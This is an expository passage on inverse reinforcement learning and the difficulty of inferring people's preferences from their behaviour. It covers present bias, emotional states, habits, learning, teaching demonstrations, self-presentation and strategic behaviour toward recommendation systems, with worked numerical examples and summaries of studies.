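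Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, studied whether an observer can distinguish this from procrastination. They used quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a relative of hyperbolic discounting that multiplies every future reward by a present-bias factor, written b here, and also by δ for each period of delay. With b = 1 a person discounts exponentially, and with b = 0.8 everything after today loses a fifth of its value on top of the exponential discount.

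In one example, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine, and the trouble of paying varies at random from day to day. One has b = 1 and the other is sophisticated with b = 0.8, and the distribution of that trouble differs slightly between them. On each day, their chances of paying, if they haven't already, differ by less than half a percentage point. Both have about a 73% chance of paying on the final day if they haven't paid by then, so a late rush is not evidence of procrastination.

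Heidhues and Strack prove that this problem is general. For any values of b and δ, and any pattern in which the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline nears, some distribution of daily costs and benefits reproduces the pattern exactly, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive. An observer therefore cannot learn anything about b from completion times without assuming something about that distribution.

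The estimate of b depends heavily on the distribution the observer assumes for the payoffs. In a second example, the person had b = 1, and the observer knew the true average and spread of her payoffs but not the shape of their distribution. He estimated b as 0.82 if he assumed a normal distribution, about 0.76 if he assumed a logistic one (which gives the same S-shaped curve as the two-option Boltzmann formula), and about 0.57 if he assumed an extreme-value one. In each case he would have diagnosed a self-control problem she didn't have, and some of these models fit so closely that he would have had little reason to doubt the diagnosis.

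An observer can learn more by asking people each day what they would pay to have someone else do the task. In Heidhues and Strack's second example, five days of answers still gave no useful information about b. Twenty days of answers determined b closely, but only if the observer already knew δ.

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about choices in general. Whatever b and δ the observer picks, he can find rewards that fit all the choices. He can narrow the possibilities by assuming that some circumstances affect future rewards but not today's. In the paper's simulations, this gave good estimates of the product of b and δ but poor estimates of each factor separately. An observer would then know roughly how much the person discounts tomorrow's rewards, but not whether she will later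 change her mind.

One suggestion is to look for preference reversals directly, or for a willingness to restrict one's own future choices. A student who asks a friend to lock away her phone until her essay is finished gives up an option and gets nothing in return that day, which she would have no reason to do if she expected to follow her plan. However, a naive student, who procrastinates but doesn't expect to, won't ask either, so an observer can't treat the absence of such requests as a sign of self-control.

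### Two reasons to join a gym

Skalse and Abate asked what an observer could learn about a person's goals from her complete policy if he already knew how she discounted future rewards. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. If she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

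A naive person joins a gym and never exercises. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate also define a *resolute* person, who sticks to her original ranking, so she joins and exercises. All three behave identically under exponential discounting.

Suppose a second naive woman enjoys being a member. Joining is worth +1 to her, and exercising is worth −1, with no later benefit. The first woman assigns the same values to joining at the start and to exercising once she has joined, so under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, both women join 73% of the time and exercise 27% of the time. Without discounting, the first would be best off exercising, for a total of 13, while the second would be best off joining and staying at home. An assistant meant to help them overcome their short-term bias would have to treat them differently, but their behaviour gives it no basis for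 doing so.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly all environments that end after a limited number of steps, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only exception they allow is when the exponential discount factor equals the fraction of a reward's value that remains after one step of delay under the person's own discounting, which is one half when k = 1.

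The result also applies beyond hyperbolic discounting, for example when a person discounts exponentially by a factor of 0.9 and the observer wants to know what she should do with a factor of 0.99. The ambiguity becomes serious when the observer tries to correct her bias, because that means applying her inferred reward function with different discounting.

The theorem guarantees that a rival reward function exists but doesn't make it plausible. Few people join gyms because they enjoy being members, so an observer with a sensible prior would favour the first explanation. Observing another choice would also help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that, once both women have joined, the gym offers them a session tomorrow that they can't cancel. Judged today, that session is worth 2 to the first woman and −0.5 to the second, so the first would book it 88% of the time and the second 38%.

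### Anger, fear and what faces reveal

Emotion can change how a person ranks their options within minutes, even if the delays stay the same. The economist George Loewenstein calls hunger, pain, craving, anger, fear and similar states "visceral", and he described a gap between these "hot" states and calm, "cold" ones. Calm people underestimate how much a hot state will affect them, and people in a hot state find it hard to imagine wanting anything else. A dieter who plans tomorrow's meals after a large lunch underestimates how hungry they will be, which is much the same mistake as the naive student's.

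For example, a woman drafts a furious email to a colleague. His goodwill is always worth 3 to her, while telling him off is worth 1 when she is calm and 5 when she is angry. With β = 1, she sends such emails 12% of the time when calm and 88% when angry. If the observer sees equally many cases from each mood but doesn't know which mood she was in, he sees her send half of the emails. He infers that she is indifferent between keeping the colleague's goodwill and telling him off, which is not true in either mood.

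He can fix this by including her mood in the state and letting the reward depend on it. But anger might also have changed her beliefs, by convincing her that the colleague meant to insult her, or her planning, by stopping her from thinking about the next meeting. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure made people plan less far ahead and large losses made them stop considering what would follow. In their road-crossing task, a pedestrian who steps back from an approaching car may be thinking fewer steps ahead, or may find being near the car unpleasant in itself.

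Cognitive scientists have also built models that infer what people want and believe from their emotional expressions, based on an assumption about what causes feelings. One simple assumption is that how pleased or disappointed people feel depends on the difference between what they get and what they expected.

This can help with the woman whose trips to the café fitted an 80% chance of a drink worth 5, a 50% chance of one worth 8 and a certain drink worth 4 equally well. If the café is open, she gains 1 more than she expected in the first case, 4 more in the second and nothing extra in the third, so how pleased she looks is evidence of both her belief and her desire. Her disappointment at finding it closed doesn't distinguish the cases, because she loses an expected 4 in each.

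But the observer now has to make a different assumption, about how strongly this woman shows her feelings. He could be wrong, since some people smile out of politeness. Her expression may also reveal what she wants in her present mood but not whether she will want it tomorrow.

### Which state speaks for her

Letting the reward depend on mood or delay can improve predictions, and sometimes that is all an assistant needs. If a woman wants dinner when she is hungry and not when she is full, neither preference is a mistake, and the assistant should bring her food when she is hungry. But an observer can model a craving for a cigarette in the same way, by adding it to the state. In that model, a smoker wants to smoke whenever she craves a cigarette, so her smoking is never a mistake for an assistant to correct.

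An assistant that follows her present ranking sends the angry email, and one that follows her calm ranking holds it back. When she is calm, she might install a program that delays angry emails, and when she is angry, she might pay to remove it. Her willingness to restrict herself shows that she ranks the options differently in the two states, but not which ranking is right. If she later regrets what she did, she is also judging from one of those states.

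*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* assumes that a person has a fast, impulsive system and a slower, deliberate one, each with its own reward function. In its example, the impulsive system gets a reward of 1 from a doughnut and 0 from a kale smoothie, while the deliberate system gets −1 and 1. The deliberate system makes the choice, but overruling the impulse carries a penalty equal to a number ψ multiplied by the reward the impulsive system loses.

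A person in this model chooses the smoothie for today only if ψ is at most 2. When she chooses for tomorrow, the impulsive system discounts the doughnut more heavily than the deliberate system does, so the doughnut is easier to resist. With discount factors of 0.6 for the impulsive system and 0.99 for the deliberate one, she chooses the smoothie for tomorrow if ψ is at most 3.3. A person with ψ = 3 therefore eats a doughnut today and orders a smoothie for tomorrow.

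The paper shows that standard IRL can misread such a person's goals and recommend changes that leave her worse off. The paper measures this by the deliberate system's reward function, which it takes to be what she truly wants. This normative assumption seems reasonable for doughnuts, but people don't always judge better when calm. For example, a woman may decide, calmly and deliberately, weeks before giving birth that she doesn't want pain relief, then ask for it during labour. She may not have known how much it would hurt when she made the earlier decision.

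The same question arises for the student with the essay. An observer who thinks she should have written it on day 0 is using a ranking she didn't hold on any of the four days, since on day 0 she preferred to work on day 1. A week before day 0, she would have agreed with him, because working on day 0 was then worth 0.14 to her and working on day 1 was worth 0.12. He can find this out by offering her the choice in advance, but he still has to decide why her ranking from a week away should count for more than her ranking on the day.

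An assistant can sometimes avoid making that decision by waiting. It could hold the angry email for an hour and then ask whether she still wants to send it. If her anger was justified, the delay does her little harm. But the assistant can't do this when the choice is urgent, as with the woman in labour.

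## Habits, reflexes, slips and learning

Holding an angry email for an hour makes sense because the woman decided to send it and can reconsider. Suppose a different woman sets off for work and arrives at her old office, although she knows the company moved a month ago. She never decided to go there, and the route doesn't reflect her current beliefs or goals.

Her drive involves both a habit and a slip. A *habit* is a response that a cue triggers directly and that repetition strengthens. Her cue is a junction where she turned left every working day for years. A *slip* is an action that differs from what the person meant to do at the time. Most habitual actions aren't slips, and her left turn wasn't one when it took her where she wanted to go. Some slips don't involve habit, such as pressing the wrong lift button because two buttons are close together. A *reflex* is a fast, automatic response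 that needs no practice, such as pulling a hand away from a hot pan.

Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of two pilots flying a plane. Someone attacks one of them, and he hits back by reflex. He might have done the same after thinking about it, or he might hate violence and wish he had ducked, so it is unclear whether the blow reflects his values. An off-the-shelf action-recognition program could label the blow as an action like any other, and IRL would then look for a reward that made it worthwhile. If the observer instead discards the blow, he assumes that it isn't evidence of what the pilot wants. Steinhardt and Evans argue that IRL can't learn which treatment is right, because its data don't include the mental processes that connect rewards to actions.

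### A reward for turning left

Suppose that turning left now makes the driver twenty minutes late, which is 3 units of reward worse for her than turning right. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she would turn left on 5% of mornings. In the month after the move, she does so on 30%. An observer who fits the formula to her behaviour infers that turning left is only 0.85 units worse for her. If he knows how much she dislikes being late, he has to add a reward of 2.15 for the left turn itself. An assistant using this reward function might suggest the old route whenever she has time to spare.

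Before the move, the observer could not tell that she was acting out of habit. She might have turned left to get to work, out of habit, or because she enjoyed the lakeside road beyond the junction. All three explanations predict a left turn every morning until something changes.

| Why she turned left | Office at the old address | Office moves, and she knows | Office moves, and she sets off from a friend's house |
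|---|---|---|---|
| To get to work | Left | Right | Drives straight to the new office |
| Habit triggered by the junction | Left | Often left | Drives straight to the new office |
| Enjoys the lakeside road | Left | Left, if she has time | Makes a detour to the lake |

If the office moves, a woman who only wanted to get to work will stop turning left, but a woman with a habit and a woman who likes the lake may both keep doing so. Starting from a friend's house separates those two, because the route avoids the junction that triggers the habit. What they do after the turn also distinguishes them, because the woman with the habit will probably turn round when she notices her mistake, whereas the woman who likes the lake will drive on.

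### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists use a deliberate version of the office move, called the outcome-devaluation test. They distinguish *goal-directed control*, in which an animal or person acts because it expects an outcome it currently wants, from *habitual control*, in which a cue triggers the action whatever the outcome is now worth. In the test, experimenters make the outcome worthless and check whether the action persists.

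In a classic version, Adams and Dickinson (1981, *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats averse to the food they had earned and the others averse to the free food, by pairing that food with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

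Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it delivered no food, so they couldn't learn during the test that pressing now led to a food they disliked. Rats averse to the earned food pressed less than rats averse to the free food. Since both groups had acquired an aversion, a general effect of illness can't explain the difference. The rats had evidently connected the lever with a particular food, so their pressing was at least partly goal-directed.

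De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe how rats press a lever less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training.

But an animal may also persist because it doesn't know that the outcome has become worthless. In other experiments that Balleine and colleagues describe, rats fell ill once after earning sucrose in a single training session. They reduced their lever pressing only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test and discovered that they now disliked it. The rats that hadn't tasted it again kept pressing, but this looks more like a false belief than a habit. (Another researcher, Rescorla, found a reduction without the second tasting, so it may not always be necessary.)

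### The mixed record in people

A 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show the same effect of practice in people. The 31 participants trained for either one or three days, pressing keys to earn two kinds of snack, and then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack more than the one-day group did.

De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through longer training and failed every time, including twice with Tricomi's task. In one of their other experiments, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and the researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students who had practised 33 times with each signal showed no stronger habits than those who had practised twice. But 33 trials is little practice compared with years of driving to work.

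Two other teams repeated Tricomi's experiment, and again the extra training made no difference. However, most people in both training groups kept pressing for the snack they had filled up on. Both teams suggested that the task created habits within a single day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a less surprising explanation, that some participants still wanted the snack. These participants may have planned to eat it later, or stopped eating before they were full. Others may have pressed the keys out of boredom.

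To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money, so that participants lost money if they pressed for the devalued outcome. Among 107 students, three days of training still had no more effect than one, but this time most responded as goal-directed people would. Those who seemed to act from habit were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In the two earlier datasets, too, habit-like responding depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

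Psychologists who overlook a person's reason for pressing the key will mistake the press for a habit. An IRL observer tends to make the opposite mistake, inferring a reason for a press that was only habitual.

Experiments that use time pressure give better evidence of human habits. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which one group practised matching four images to four keys for 4,000 trials and another for about 40. The researchers then swapped two of the keys. When people had to respond very quickly, the group with more practice pressed the old keys more often. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did equally well. So the habit remained, but people could override it if they had time.

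Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) report in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* that, even under time pressure, devaluation tests and tests with switched responses gave different results. Laboratory experiments may also miss habits that matter in daily life. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* points out that everyday habits take weeks or months to form in familiar surroundings, while most experiments limit practice to a short period in an unfamiliar place. Weak laboratory effects therefore don't show that the driver has no habit. If Hardwick's results carry over to driving, an observer should be most suspicious of what she does when she is hurried or distracted.

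### Habits without values

How much a habit reveals about what someone wants depends on how it formed. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes one account, in which people learn a long-run value for each action from past rewards and later act on that stored value without considering whether the action suits their present needs. Such a habit is out of date but still contains information about what the person used to find rewarding.

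Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, argue that habits don't store values at all. In their model, taking an action directly strengthens the tendency to take it again, whatever the outcome. This accounts for persistence after devaluation, and also for people's tendency to repeat their previous choices in experiments. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses the same learning equation for a repeated action:

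H_new = H_old + α(A − H_old)

In this equation, which has no term for reward, H is the habit's strength, A is its maximum strength, and α sets how quickly the habit grows. If H starts at 0, with A = 1 and α = 0.05, the habit reaches a strength of 0.40 after 10 repetitions and 0.95 after 60.

The two accounts can lead an observer to different conclusions about the same person. Suppose roadworks force a keen cyclist to take the bus for six months, and she dislikes every ride. If habits store past rewards, cycling still has the higher stored value when the road reopens, so she should go back to it. If habits depend only on repetition, she may stay on the bus. An observer who believes that habits store past rewards and sees her stay on the bus will conclude that she came to like it.

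Some evidence from humans supports a role for repetition in habits. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response separately from how rewarding it was. Choosing a response more often during training led to a stronger habit at test, and this kind of habit had little relation to measures based on value.

If Miller and colleagues are right, an observer with a complete record of the cyclist's past actions could estimate the strength of her habit without knowing what she wants. He could then allow for the habit when interpreting her later choices, although he would need to know how quickly her habits form and how often she overrides them. He should also give more weight to choices she made before the habit formed, since her bicycle rides before the roadworks are better evidence of her preferences than her bus rides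 afterwards.

### People who are still learning

People who are new to a task change their behaviour as they learn, which violates Ramachandran and Amir's assumption of a fixed policy. Someone exploring a music service may play jazz for a week to find out whether she likes it, and an observer who treats that week like any other will overestimate her interest in jazz.

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) model a learner who estimates how good each action is, chooses by applying the Boltzmann formula to her estimates, and updates them after each attempt. The observer simulates such a learner for every candidate reward function, gives each simulated learner the real learner's experiences, and checks which one would have been most likely to act as she did.

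In the simplest example, one action usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana, but with probability ε the person gets the other fruit. Suppose her favourite fruit is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and β = 1. If she knows how the actions work and ε = 0, she chooses the action for her favourite 88% of the time. If ε = 0.5, both actions are equally good, so her choices give no evidence of which fruit she prefers.

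A learner who knows nothing chooses her first action at random. Suppose it gives her an apple, and she takes that result as her estimate of the action's value. She then repeats the action 73% of the time if she likes apples and 27% of the time if she prefers bananas. These rates don't depend on ε, because she is reacting to the fruit she got. Giles and Chan found that the informed person's choices revealed more when ε was small, and the learner's revealed more when it was large.

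A learner's behaviour can even help an observer distinguish between reward functions that an expert's complete policy leaves open. Giles and Chan constructed four reward functions that produce identical behaviour in someone who already knows the values. When β = 5, the observer could identify the right one with near certainty from the learner's behaviour. Suppose two options are either both worth 5 or both worth −5. An expert is indifferent either way. A learner who expects 0 from anything untried will usually stay with her first option if it gives her 5 and switch if it gives her −5. But this depends on what she expected. If she had expected 10, she would probably have switched either way, and an observer who assumed that she expected 0 would infer that the options were worth −5 even when they were worth 5.

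In another simulation, people crossed a slippery grid, with 25 possible reward functions. The learner could be more informative than the expert when β was 2, but the expert was more informative when β was 10. After 181 attempts, an observer who mistook the learner for someone with a fixed policy gave the true reward function a probability barely above the 4% he started with. Mistaking an expert for a learner was about as harmful. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong usually did less damage. With one learner, for example, the observer still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% under most of the rules he might have assumed.

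The wrong model did worst on the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. But this practice also discards the early attempts, in which a learner may reveal the most to an observer with the right model. Giles and Chan tested only simulated people, so their results don't show whether real people learn this way.

### What an observer can guarantee

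In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) make two alternative assumptions about a learner and ask what an observer can prove about her goals under each, without knowing exactly how she learns. The learner sees the reward for each action, but the observer sees only her actions and the situations in which she takes them.

One assumption is that she is a *no-regret* learner, which means that her average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Her regret is the total reward she has missed by not acting in the best way from the start. For example, she might miss 10 in the first 100 steps and 100 in the first 10,000, so her average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The observer can then guess that the best action is whatever she did last time. If she faces the same choice every time and rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who follows these guesses misses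 at most 1 more in total reward than her regret bound.

But he can't reliably learn anything about her preferences beyond her best action. Suppose a woman orders the same curry every evening. She has no regret whether she loves curry and hates everything else on the menu or likes every dish equally. An assistant could safely order the curry for her but wouldn't know what to choose if the restaurant runs out of it.

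The observer can instead assume that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates that approach the true values over time. Her occasional choices of other dishes then show how much she likes them. The observer counts how often she picks each option and uses the formula to infer her values. For example, suppose she is choosing films and values thrillers at 1 more than comedies, with β = 1, but picks both equally often for the first 100 evenings, before she learns this. The observer will estimate the difference at about 0.47 after 200 evenings, 0.89 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000.

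Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the error of this method. The bound applies only once she has tried every option, and it weakens if she rarely chooses some of them. The observer also has to know β. For the same kind of learner, they conjecture but don't prove guarantees about how well an observer could match her eventual policy or her best action. They leave learners with limited planning ability to future work.

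The no-regret assumption also excludes people with bad habits. If the cyclist stays on the bus after the road reopens, she loses the same amount every day and her average regret never reaches zero. An observer who assumes she is a no-regret learner will conclude that the bus is best for her.

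## Behaviour that changes because it is observed

Someone who knows that a machine is watching her to learn what she wants may act differently than she would alone, unlike the learners that Giles and Chan simulated. Suppose a woman cooks a chicken in front of a household robot. She washes her hands for longer than usual so that the robot will notice that she washes them after touching raw meat. She makes a sauce from scratch to seem a good cook. She avoids the microwave, although she often uses it, because she doesn't want the robot to start microwaving her dinners. She doesn't lick the spoon, because her guests are in the room.

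Her long hand-washing is *teaching*, meant to give the observer a true belief. Making her own sauce is *self-presentation*, meant to give him a flattering one. Avoiding the microwave is *strategic behaviour*, meant to change what the system does later. Not licking the spoon is *norm-following*, which needn't be meant to affect anyone's beliefs. An observer who overlooks these reasons will conclude that she likes running water and home-made sauce and dislikes microwaves.

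### Demonstrations meant to teach

The hand-washing example comes from Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), who compare people doing a task with people showing someone else how to do it. A *literal demonstrator* simply does the task. If d is a whole trajectory, meaning a complete sequence of states and actions, and R(d) is its total reward, she picks it with probability

P(d | R) ∝ exp(β R(d))

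A *literal observer* applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that he is watching such a person. A *teaching demonstrator* considers what this observer would believe after each trajectory, and chooses by

P_teach(d | R) ∝ P_literal(R | d)^α

where α works like β and sets how reliably she picks the most convincing trajectory.

Suppose a woman is taking her bins to the green gate, and a robot has to learn whether they go there or to the blue gate. The main path forks behind a hedge, where the robot can't see which gate she goes to. A longer path on the left leads to the green gate and reduces her reward by 2, and a similar path on the right leads to the blue gate. Taking the right path and walking back to the green gate would reduce her reward by 4. With β = 1, a literal demonstrator takes the main path 87% of the time and the left path 12%. A literal robot that sees her take the main path still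 assigns the two gates equal probability, but if it sees her take the left path, it assigns the green gate a probability of 88%. A teaching demonstrator with α = 1 therefore takes the left path 59% of the time and the main path 33%.

Suppose another observer already knows where the bins go and uses the same record to find out which paths she likes. If he assumes she is a literal demonstrator, he infers that the left path is worth 0.57 more to her than the main path. The left path is really worth 2 less, so he has to add a reward of 2.57 for the path itself. An assistant with this reward function would send her the long way round even when she was alone and in a hurry.

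In the teaching formula, the penalty for the walk matters only through its effect on the robot's belief. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a model in which the demonstrator also cares about the task itself. She gets her ordinary reward plus κ times any increase in the literal observer's belief in the true reward function. The left path raises that belief by 0.38 but lowers her ordinary reward by 2, so she prefers it to the main path only if κ is above about 5.3.

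### Showing and doing

In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues had 59 people move through a grid with three possible goals. They paid one group for reaching the right goal. They told the second group that a partner who didn't know the goal would see their moves, and paid them according to how well the partner did. Entering a goal was enough to reveal it, but the second group still chose a route that pointed to their goal early in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the first. The second group also swerved more often on the way to one of the goals, which the model hadn't predicted.

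The second experiment used a grid of coloured tiles, where each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. The 58 participants knew which colours were safe. Those who were showing crossed a greater variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used plain white ones. They also revisited places more often, an average of 1.38 times compared with 0.10. Both groups won about the same number of points. Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which inferred the rewards more accurately from showing than from doing.

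This does not contradict the example of the bins, because Ho and colleagues had constrained the algorithm so that only the goal tile could have a positive reward. If someone circled on purple tiles, the algorithm could infer at most that purple was harmless, which was true. Without the constraint, it might have concluded that the person liked purple.

### When the observer doesn't know whether it is a lesson

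An observer can allow for teaching by applying Bayes' rule to the teaching formula instead of the literal one, but this leads to a different mistake if the person wasn't teaching. In an example from Milli and Dragan, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal demonstrator is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a teaching demonstrator always walks on the grass. If it isn't allowed, both demonstrators use the pavement.

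Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to the grass being allowed and forbidden, then sees someone on the pavement. Its probability that the grass is allowed falls to one third if it assumes literal behaviour, and to zero if it assumes the person is teaching. The table shows the average squared difference between the robot's probability and the truth, counting "allowed" as 1 and "forbidden" as 0.

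| | She is teaching | She is just walking |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes teaching | 0 | 0.25 |
| Robot assumes literal behaviour | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking literal behaviour, such as an ordinary walk, for teaching is never better than mistaking teaching for literal behaviour, as long as the person and the robot share the same measure of success. A teacher chooses her demonstrations with a literal robot in mind, so she does at least as well with that robot as a literal demonstrator does. A literal robot already responds as well as possible to a literal demonstrator, so a robot that expects teaching can't do better with that demonstrator.

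With the numbers in the table, however, a robot would do better to assume teaching than literal behaviour if more than 60% of demonstrators were teaching.

Milli and Dragan tested both assumptions on the routes from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, counting how often each robot picked the right one of eight reward functions. The robot designed to expect teaching did better than the literal robot with simulated teachers, but slightly worse with the real people who had been asked to teach, although the latter difference wasn't statistically significant.

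One reason may be that some of these people weren't teaching. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those showing it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest behaved literally, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But 90% was still higher than the literal robot's accuracy in the simulation, so real people must also depart from the teaching model in other ways. A later account of demonstration by Ho, Cushman and colleagues treats pauses, repetition and exaggeration as significant, and a model that considers only which tiles someone crosses would miss the pauses.

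A model that allowed for a mixture of teaching and literal behaviour predicted people's moves much better but didn't make the robot's inferences more accurate. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen in a small example with two possible goals and nine demonstrations. One model makes the demonstrations four times as probable as the other does, yet gives the true goals a lower joint probability, 0.125 compared with 0.148. The observer initially treats the goals as equally likely, although one is twice as common in the data, and the less accurate model happens to offset that error.

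These results favour assuming literal behaviour when the observer is unsure, but they don't cover the mistake about the bins. Both robots considered only reward functions in which a coloured tile was harmless or carried a penalty, so neither could infer that someone liked a colour. The proof also concerns the robot that the person is trying to teach, whereas the observer who misread the woman's walk to the gate was using a lesson meant for a different observer.

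### Acting for an audience

The formula for teaching can also describe self-presentation if the demonstrator picks trajectories that make the observer believe in the reward function she wants to seem to have, whether or not it is her own. If every job applicant cares only about seeming hard-working, the lazy and the diligent will behave identically, and the observer will learn what applicants think he admires but not how they differ.

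Most people also care about what they are doing, so their behaviour is a compromise between their own preferences and other people's approval. Suppose the bus is worth 1 more to a commuter than cycling, but her colleagues' approval adds 2 to the value of cycling when they can see her arrive. With β = 1, she cycles on 73% of mornings when they are watching and 27% when they aren't. An observer who records only the mornings when they are watching infers that cycling is worth 1 more to her than the bus.

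The best-known evidence that people act differently when watched comes from Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago, where engineers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927 and measured workers' output. According to the usual account, output rose after every change, even when the light became dimmer. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, analysed the original data, which experts had thought were lost. They found that the engineers had always changed the lighting on a Monday. Output rose sharply on those days, but it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because the factory produced little on Saturdays and closed on Sundays.

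Levitt and List found that output was 3% to 4% higher during the experiments than before they began, but the difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and the same month. That comparison could miss a gradual response to being studied, so they left open whether the experiments had caused the difference. They also found weak signs that workers responded more to artificial light, which the experimenters controlled, than to daylight, though a typical change in artificial light altered output by less than 1%. An observer therefore can't assume that watching people has a standard effect and subtract it.

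What people think an observer values may affect their behaviour more than whether they are observed. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) asked 513 people to imagine applying to a college and told them either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20, compared with 4.82). They were also more likely to think their assessor valued analytical qualities.

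In a later study, Goergen and colleagues added a group of people who described themselves without expecting any assessment. People who expected an AI assessor again described themselves as more analytical than this group or people who expected a human assessor. These studies measured how people said they would approach a task, so they don't show that anyone would work more analytically. In a pilot study with real job applications, freelancers who expected an AI assessor also described themselves as more analytical, but Goergen and colleagues couldn't guarantee that they had assigned people to groups at random. If applicants seem more analytical after an employer switches from human to AI assessment, the same kinds of people may be describing themselves differently.

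### The last slice of cake

People also follow norms in front of others, even when they aren't trying to impress or teach them. Suppose a guest at a party values a slice of cake at 2 more than going without, but the embarrassment of taking the last slice in front of the others would subtract 4 from that value. With β = 1, he takes a slice 88% of the time when two are left and 12% of the time when only one is. An observer who only sees him when one slice is left will infer that he would rather go without cake, and an assistant that made this inference might stop buying it for him.

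The observer can correct this mistake by including the number of slices and the presence of other people in the state. But he still needs to know why the guest holds back. If the guest wants somebody else to have the cake, he will also leave it when he is alone in the kitchen and more guests are on their way. If he is only following a norm that holds in front of others, he will usually eat it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* uses a default policy for habits and norms. Such a policy would explain why the guest leaves the last slice without deciding to, but it would also have to depend on who is in the room.

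### Steering the system

A user of a video service may skip something she would enjoy because of what she expects the service to show her next if she watches it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a naive user, who responds to each item in whatever way she enjoys most at the time, from a strategic user, who tries to maximise her total enjoyment over all the items she will see. The strategic user's choices depend on how she thinks the algorithm works, even if she is wrong about it.

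For example, a woman values watching a cat video at 1 and skipping it at 0. She believes that if she watches it, her next ten videos will all be about cats and worth only 0.2 each, because she will soon tire of them. If she skips it, she expects a mixture worth 0.5 each. Watching is therefore worth 3 in total and skipping 5. With β = 1, she watches only 12% of the time, and an observer who assumes that she is naive infers that the cat video is worth −2 to her. If she thought that the algorithm noticed only her likes, she could watch the video without clicking "like", and the same tastes would produce a different record.

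To test whether people behave strategically, Cen and colleagues built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people. They told one group that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other that the study was meant to find out what music people in general like. Before the main session, they told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and others nothing about how it worked. The player actually chose songs at random in both listening sessions, so the algorithm couldn't have caused any differences in behaviour.

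People who thought the algorithm was tracking their likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those who thought it was tracking their listening time. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. People who heard about listening time also rated fewer songs than those who heard nothing about the algorithm, although neither group's instructions mentioned ratings. This suggests that people weren't just doing what the instructions hinted at.

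One result fits the strategic explanation less well. If people were adapting to the algorithm to get better recommendations, information about how it worked should have affected those who expected recommendations more than those who didn't. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference. People who rate more songs also aren't necessarily misrepresenting their tastes, and if their ratings are honest, the observer gets better data.

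What participants wrote afterwards is clearer evidence of misleading behaviour. One wanted to hear more punk, so they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that the service wouldn't recommend too many similar ones. Cen and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify the answers in ten sessions. On average it counted 47% as clear accounts of strategic behaviour, but the share varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

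This makes it hard to judge whether a change to a recommendation system has worked. If users click "like" more often after the change, they may prefer the new recommendations, or they may be working harder to correct them.

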